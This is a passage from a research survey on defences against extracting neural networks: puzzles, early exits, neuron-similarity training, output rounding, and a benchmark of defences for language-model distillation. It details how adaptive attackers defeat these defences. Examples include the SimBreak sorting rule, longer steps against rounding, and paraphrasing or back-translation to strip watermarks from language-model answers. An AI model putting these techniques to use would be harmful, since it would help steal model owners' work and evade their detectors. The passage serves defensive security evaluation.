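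Two adaptive attackers who knew the defence and trained their copies with the same entropy terms reached 57.6% and 59.1% on CIFAR-10, only a few points above the 53.9% reached without that knowledge. Response times might help an attacker more, because they could show which answers came from the first exit. The attacker could then discard those answers, unless the service delayed them to hide the difference.

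### Recovering the weights behind a puzzle or an exit

Neither paper tests an attack that recovers weights. Puzzles leave the answers exact, so such an attack would need the same number of queries as it does without them. However, its inputs look nothing like ordinary images and would probably have a high privacy cost. If each query took 2.1 seconds, the average for Knockoff on MNIST, the 602,000 queries for the 784-32-1 network would take about 15 days on one machine, or about one day on fifteen machines.

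Early exits change the function the network computes. The output can jump where a query crosses a threshold, and the published procedure also draws random noise for each answer, which would disturb the slope measurements. Without that noise, queries that stop at the first exit would be answered by an ordinary shallow network, which is probably easier to recover than the full one.

Luan and colleagues tested an attack that estimates the width of the layer just before the output. They set this width to 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 at five exits, and the attack returned 137, which matches none of them. The attack assumes a single fixed network, so an attacker who first sorted the answers by exit might do better.

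## What the claims assume about the attacker and how adaptive attacks test them

Claims about defences rest on assumptions, as does the layer-width attack on Dynamic Neural Fortresses. A defence may fail if a real attacker wants, sees or knows something that the attacker in the experiments did not. The table lists the main assumptions behind six defences. A dash means that the assumption makes little difference to that defence.

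| Defence | Attacker's goal | What the attacker sees | Architecture | Knows the defence | Precision | Data | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic layers | Weights | Scores | Hidden | Not tested | Not stated | Any inputs | – |
| *MimosaNet* | A disguised copy | Model file | In the file | Partly | High | – | – |
| *ModelObfuscator* | A reusable copy | Model file | Disguised | No | – | – | – |
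| *NeurObfuscator* | Architecture | Traces | Hidden | No | – | Traces of unprotected networks | – |
| Puzzles | Behaviour | Labels or logits | Similar to the copy's | In some tests | – | Unrelated images | One |
| Early exits | Behaviour | Labels or probabilities | – | In two tests | – | Unrelated or generated images | – |

For each defence, dropping one assumption removes most or all of the added cost.

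| Defence | Assumption to drop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic layers | The attacker wants the weights | Training a substitute model takes about as much effort as before |
| *MimosaNet* | The attacker tests groups of neurons one by one | Merging neurons with proportional weights removes the added ones |
| *ModelObfuscator* | The attacker only reads the file | A tool that watches the program run recovers 98.76% of the weight tables |
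| *NeurObfuscator* | The attacker has never seen a protected network | A translator trained on protected networks cuts the layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.20 |
| Puzzles | The attacker lacks suitable images | Querying takes at most 1.2 times as long |
| Early exits | The attacker lacks suitable images | The attacker gets the same accurate answers as customers |

The results for parasitic layers and early exits are inferences, because nobody appears to have run those tests. An attacker who used many accounts would also get around the puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues note that attackers with suitable data need only labels, while those without it may need logits. Withholding logits would therefore mostly hinder attackers without suitable data, who are also the ones the puzzles mostly hinder.

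According to Zhao et al., current theory cannot quantify the limits of extraction, so the evidence for a defence is usually that attacks on it have failed. These failures are weak evidence unless the attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Carlini and colleagues point out that, even with this kind of testing, cryptographers took decades to design encryption that withstands attackers who choose their own inputs.

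### Training neurons to be similar

TraintoDefend, the training method by Kurian and Aysu, adds no computation to the deployed network, so the owner's factor d is exactly 1. But the evidence for it, like the evidence an owner might offer for added layers, is that an existing attack works on ordinary networks and fails on protected ones.

Ordinary training reduces a task loss, which measures the errors in the network's predictions. TraintoDefend adds a penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer:

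total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (weight of neuron i − matching weight of neuron j)²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons and all their inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons A and B from the earlier example have weights (2, 1) and (1, −1), so the sum is (2 − 1)² + (1 + 1)² = 5. Training can lower the sum by moving the two lists of weights closer together.

A layer of eight neurons has 28 pairs. Kurian and Aysu describe a sum over all of them, but their formula covers only the seven pairs of neighbouring neurons. They also suggest protecting only the first layer, because the attack can't proceed to later layers without recovering it.

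The experiments covered 13 small networks, six trained on random data and seven on MNIST digits. The attack succeeded on the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, using between 655,000 and 12 million queries. On the protected networks, it had not succeeded after 48 hours, the cutoff for counting an attack as a failure. The defence changed accuracy on the digits by less than one percentage point.

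Taken at face value, these times imply that the attacker's factor a is at least 12 for the slowest extraction and over 200 for the fastest, with no runtime overhead for the owner.

### What the 48 hours measured

A time limit gives a lower bound on effort only for the program that ran out of time. A program that keeps repeating a step that can't succeed will fail whether the limit is 48 hours or 480. The factor of 12 would then reflect only the limit the experimenters chose.

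Attacks can also run out of time on unprotected networks, as the one in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* did before *Navigating the Deep* improved on it.

Kurian and Aysu's account suggests the attack was stuck. The attack program sorts its observations into groups until it has as many groups as the layer has neurons. On protected networks it found too few groups, collected more critical points and tried again without success. Kurian and Aysu took this to mean that some neurons shared a signature. They acknowledge that their defence doesn't improve theoretical security and that the attack still runs in polynomial time.

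The times in this comparison also probably cover only the first layer of each network, so "extracted" may not mean that the whole network was recovered. Kurian and Aysu list 12,560 parameters for every network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, whether it has two, three or eight hidden layers. The first layer alone has that many (784 × 16 weights and 16 biases). This would explain why they needed just 5.7 million queries for the network with eight hidden layers, while the attack in *Navigating the Deep* used 592 million on a network of the same size and still did not finish.

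To avoid relying on a time limit, Kurian and Aysu also estimated the attack's chance of success from the weights. They calculated the share of inputs that lie between two neurons' hyperplanes, where one neuron is active and the other is not. For the least similar pair of first-layer neurons in one network, the defence reduced this share from 0.74 to 0.0017.

That measure would suit an attacker who tried inputs at random, but this attacker finds a point on one hyperplane and takes a short step from it. Suppose two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and 1.1x₁ + x₂ before the ReLU, and both inputs range from −1 to 1. About 2.5% of inputs lie between the hyperplanes. At (1, −1), a critical point of the first neuron, the second neuron's value is 0.1. Any step along x₁ shorter than about 0.09 switches only the first neuron, so the attacker can measure that neuron on its own even though the hyperplanes are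 close together.

### The step that failed

To find out which part of the attack was failing, Wu and colleagues examined six protected MNIST networks that Kurian and Aysu had published. The attack could still find corners, and it could still isolate single neurons when its steps were short enough.

The attack failed when it sorted the observations by neuron, because similar neurons can satisfy the original matching rule by accident. Wu and colleagues inspected the groups in four networks, and in each network false matches involved every first-layer neuron. The attack therefore couldn't separate the neurons, although their signatures were still readable.

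Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one they call SimBreak. For two observations p and q, it uses all the weights that both contain to find the factor s that best turns q into p, then measures the remaining difference:

- s = (p · q) / (q · q)
- direction distance = |p − s × q| / |p|

Here p · q is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |p| is the square root of p · p. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst possible match.

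Suppose p is (2, 1, 1, 4) and q is (4, 2, 2, −2). Halving q makes three of the four weights agree, which might satisfy the original rule because that rule only counts agreements. SimBreak computes a scale factor of s = 1/7 and a distance of 0.99, so it keeps the observations separate. It also checks whether the biases agree under the same factor, because neurons with parallel hyperplanes have the same weight ratios but different biases.

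| Hidden layers | False matches, original rule | First-layer signatures recovered, original rule | With SimBreak | Critical points used with SimBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 8 neurons | 83 | 0% | 100% | 27 |
| Two of 16 | 337 | 0% | 100% | 52 |
| Two of 32 | 12,338 | 0% | 100% | 97 |
| Two of 64 | 50,074 | 0% | 100% | 200 |
| Three of 16 | Not reported | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Eight of 16 | Not reported | 0% | 100% | 56 |

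The largest relative error in the recovered weights was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The attacker needed only a better way of sorting the answers to the same kind of query.

### How much of the network the attacker recovered

The 100% refers to signatures in the first layer. Wu and colleagues do not report recovering any signs or deeper layers, and they did not produce a finished copy. They give no running times, so their results don't provide a value for a.

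Similar neurons could make the signs harder to recover. The neuron wiggle works because a step aimed at one neuron changes the others much less, which isn't true if their weights point in nearly the same direction. But the first layers of these networks have at most 64 neurons and 784 inputs, so the attacker can usually find a step that changes one neuron without changing the others. If the neurons are very similar, such a step changes the target neuron only a little, so rounding errors matter more.

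If the owner protects only the first layer, the later layers should be about as easy to recover as in an ordinary network. An attacker could therefore probably extract the networks with two hidden layers in full, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it. The network with eight hidden layers might still resist full extraction, as an unprotected network of that size did in *Navigating the Deep*.

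### Rounding the answers

A service can also defend itself by rounding its outputs, which takes almost no computation. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that rounding confidence scores to three or four decimal places severely weakened its attack on some models but had no effect on regression trees.

*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT course project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests rounding against the 2020 weight-recovery attack. The defended service rounds each output to a multiple of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. The attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or fewer. Rounding to 32 bits changes an output by about one part in ten billion on average, so the defence seems to have no drawback.

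The attack fails because its steps are so short that rounding hides the change in output. An attacker who knows about the rounding can take longer steps, as long as no neuron switches on or off along the way. Suppose the true slope is 3 and the service rounds outputs to 18 bits, which makes them multiples of about 0.0000076. If the attacker queries points 0.000001 to either side of an input, the two outputs differ by 0.000006 before rounding, and the measured slope is either 0 or about 3.8. If the points are 0.01 to either side, the outputs differ by 0.06, and the error in the slope is at most 0.0004.

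In the adapted attack, the attacker lengthens each step until the two outputs are about 64 rounding steps apart. A check at the midpoint detects most corners in between, and the attacker then shortens the step. Noman and colleagues ran this attack on two architectures with one hidden layer, three times each:

| Bits | Average relative change in output | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
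| 32 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 runs | 6 of 6 runs |
| 20 | Not reported | Not reported | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | Not reported | Not reported | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The adapted attack counts as successful if the copy's average error is less than half the average size of the target's output, which is a very loose standard for weight recovery. On a larger network with layers of 80, 40 and 1, the copy was still off by 12% after 7.7 million queries at 32 bits. The 2020 attack took 371,000 queries to make an almost exact copy of a slightly larger unrounded network. Rounding therefore made this attacker send about 20 times as many queries for a much worse copy, although a better adapted attack might need fewer.

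Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to 8 bits is safe. But in their only test of a network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack succeeded at 8 bits with an error of about 11%. Attacks that use only labels are further evidence that no number of bits is safe. Someone training a substitute model would hardly notice a change of five parts per million.

### Ten defences for language models

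A defence can also look effective because the experimenters chose an attack that it happens to hinder. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defences for language models under matched conditions. None adds layers to the target, but the experimental design would suit defences that do.

The attacker sees only text, sends 1,000 queries and trains a smaller public model on the answers. In the defence tests, the target is Qwen2.5-72B (about 72 billion parameters) and the substitute starts as Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion). For each attack, the researchers train one substitute on ordinary answers and another on protected answers to the same queries. They compare the two substitutes' average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measure how closely each substitute's answers resemble the target's on 3,000 other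 prompts.

Three of the defences are meant to make the target's answers less useful for training a substitute. ADS changes how the target selects its words, DOGe uses a specially trained final layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each complete answer. The researchers tested each defence against three attacks. SeqKD trains the substitute directly on the answers, QEDKS builds follow-up questions from earlier answers, and SODA trains the substitute to prefer the target's answers to its own. The table gives the substitute's accuracy.

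| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

ADS would have looked moderately effective in a test against QEDKS alone, but against SODA the substitute did slightly better with the defence than without it. Each result appears to come from a single training run, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

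These small effects may also reflect how little the attackers copied. In separate tests with Llama models, increasing the number of SeqKD queries from 100 to 10,000 changed the substitute's accuracy from 60.7% to 60.5%. The substitute was already a capable assistant before this training, but the researchers do not report its accuracy at that point. If copying improved its accuracy only slightly, there was little gain for a defence to prevent.

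An attack's measured success also depends on the choice of measure. In the Llama tests with 1,000 queries, SeqKD and another attack, Model Leeching, both reached about 61% accuracy, but SeqKD's similarity score was 0.337 and Model Leeching's was 0.073. Model Leeching trains on extracted answers instead of full responses, so its substitute solved the problems about as well as SeqKD's without writing like the target.

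Three other defences look for suspicious queries. Two of them flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, but none of the three flagged more than 5% of the batches from SeqKD, which uses ordinary-looking questions.

The remaining four defences try to identify a stolen model after training. Three of them hide a signal in the target's answers that a substitute should inherit. An adaptive attacker tried to remove this signal by paraphrasing the answers, or by translating them into French and back, before training. With the Radioactivity defence, translation raised the detector's p-value from 0.309 to 0.797. A lower p-value is stronger evidence of copying, but 0.309 is already very weak evidence, so there was little signal to remove. Translation also reduced the substitute's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

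A defence has to work against the ordinary attack before an adaptive attack can show that it fails. The benchmark includes no adaptive attacks on the three defences meant to spoil the training data, and it tests each defence against at most three of its six attacks.

### A test for added layers

A direct test of parasitic layers could start with a network that attackers can already extract, such as the 784-32-1 network extracted with 602,000 queries in 2020. A parasite covering 16 of the 32 hidden neurons would add 112 ReLU units and about 4,800 multiplications to the existing 25,120, so the owner's factor d would be about 1.19. To be worthwhile against weight recovery, the parasite would have to raise the number of queries well above 717,000, or 1.19 times the original number.

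In an adaptive test, the attacker should know where the parasite is, how many layers and filters it has, and how the owner trained it, but not its weights. A separate run with an attacker who doesn't know about the parasite would show how much secrecy adds to the protection. The adversarial examples that Chabanne and colleagues used as a proxy came from the unprotected network, so they correspond at best to this uninformed attacker.

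The experimenter should measure failures at each step of the attack:

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Finding corners | Share of neurons found for a given number of queries |
| Measuring slopes | Error in the signatures, and share of probes that switch two neurons |
| Sorting observations | False matches and missed matches |
| Recovering signs | Share of wrong signs |
| Peeling off layers | Growth in error from one layer to the next |

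Giving a step correct results from the earlier steps would show whether it fails by itself or because of earlier errors. If one step fails much more often on the protected network, the experimenter should try to repair that step and rerun the attack, as Wu and colleagues did with the sorting rule.

The test also needs parasites of several sizes, because a result at one size can't show how the number of extra queries grows with the number of added units. The parasite could cover 4, 9, 16 or 25 neurons, which would add 28, 63, 112 or 175 ReLU units. If the number of extra queries grows only in proportion to the added units, the owner gains little. If every 28 added units multiply the number of queries by the same factor, the growth is exponential.

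If a run reaches its time limit, the experimenter should report the result as a lower bound, along with how far the attack got and whether it was still making progress. The experimenter should also run the attack several times because it depends on random choices. Even if ten independent runs all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Tests of the parasite need a separate control for numerical precision. Abad and colleagues found that most slope measurements fail in 16-bit arithmetic even without a defence, so a failed attack at that precision would not be evidence that the parasite works.

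The experimenter should also train substitute models on the answers of both the protected and the unprotected network. An attacker can choose the lowest-effort method that achieves their goal, so both effort values in the attacker's factor a should come from the lowest-effort successful attack.

Suppose the parasite raises the cost of weight recovery from $602 to $6,020, while a substitute with 98% fidelity costs $12 either way. Then a is 10 for an attacker who needs near-exact equivalence and can get it only by recovering the weights, but 1 for an attacker who is satisfied with 98% fidelity and can train the substitute instead.
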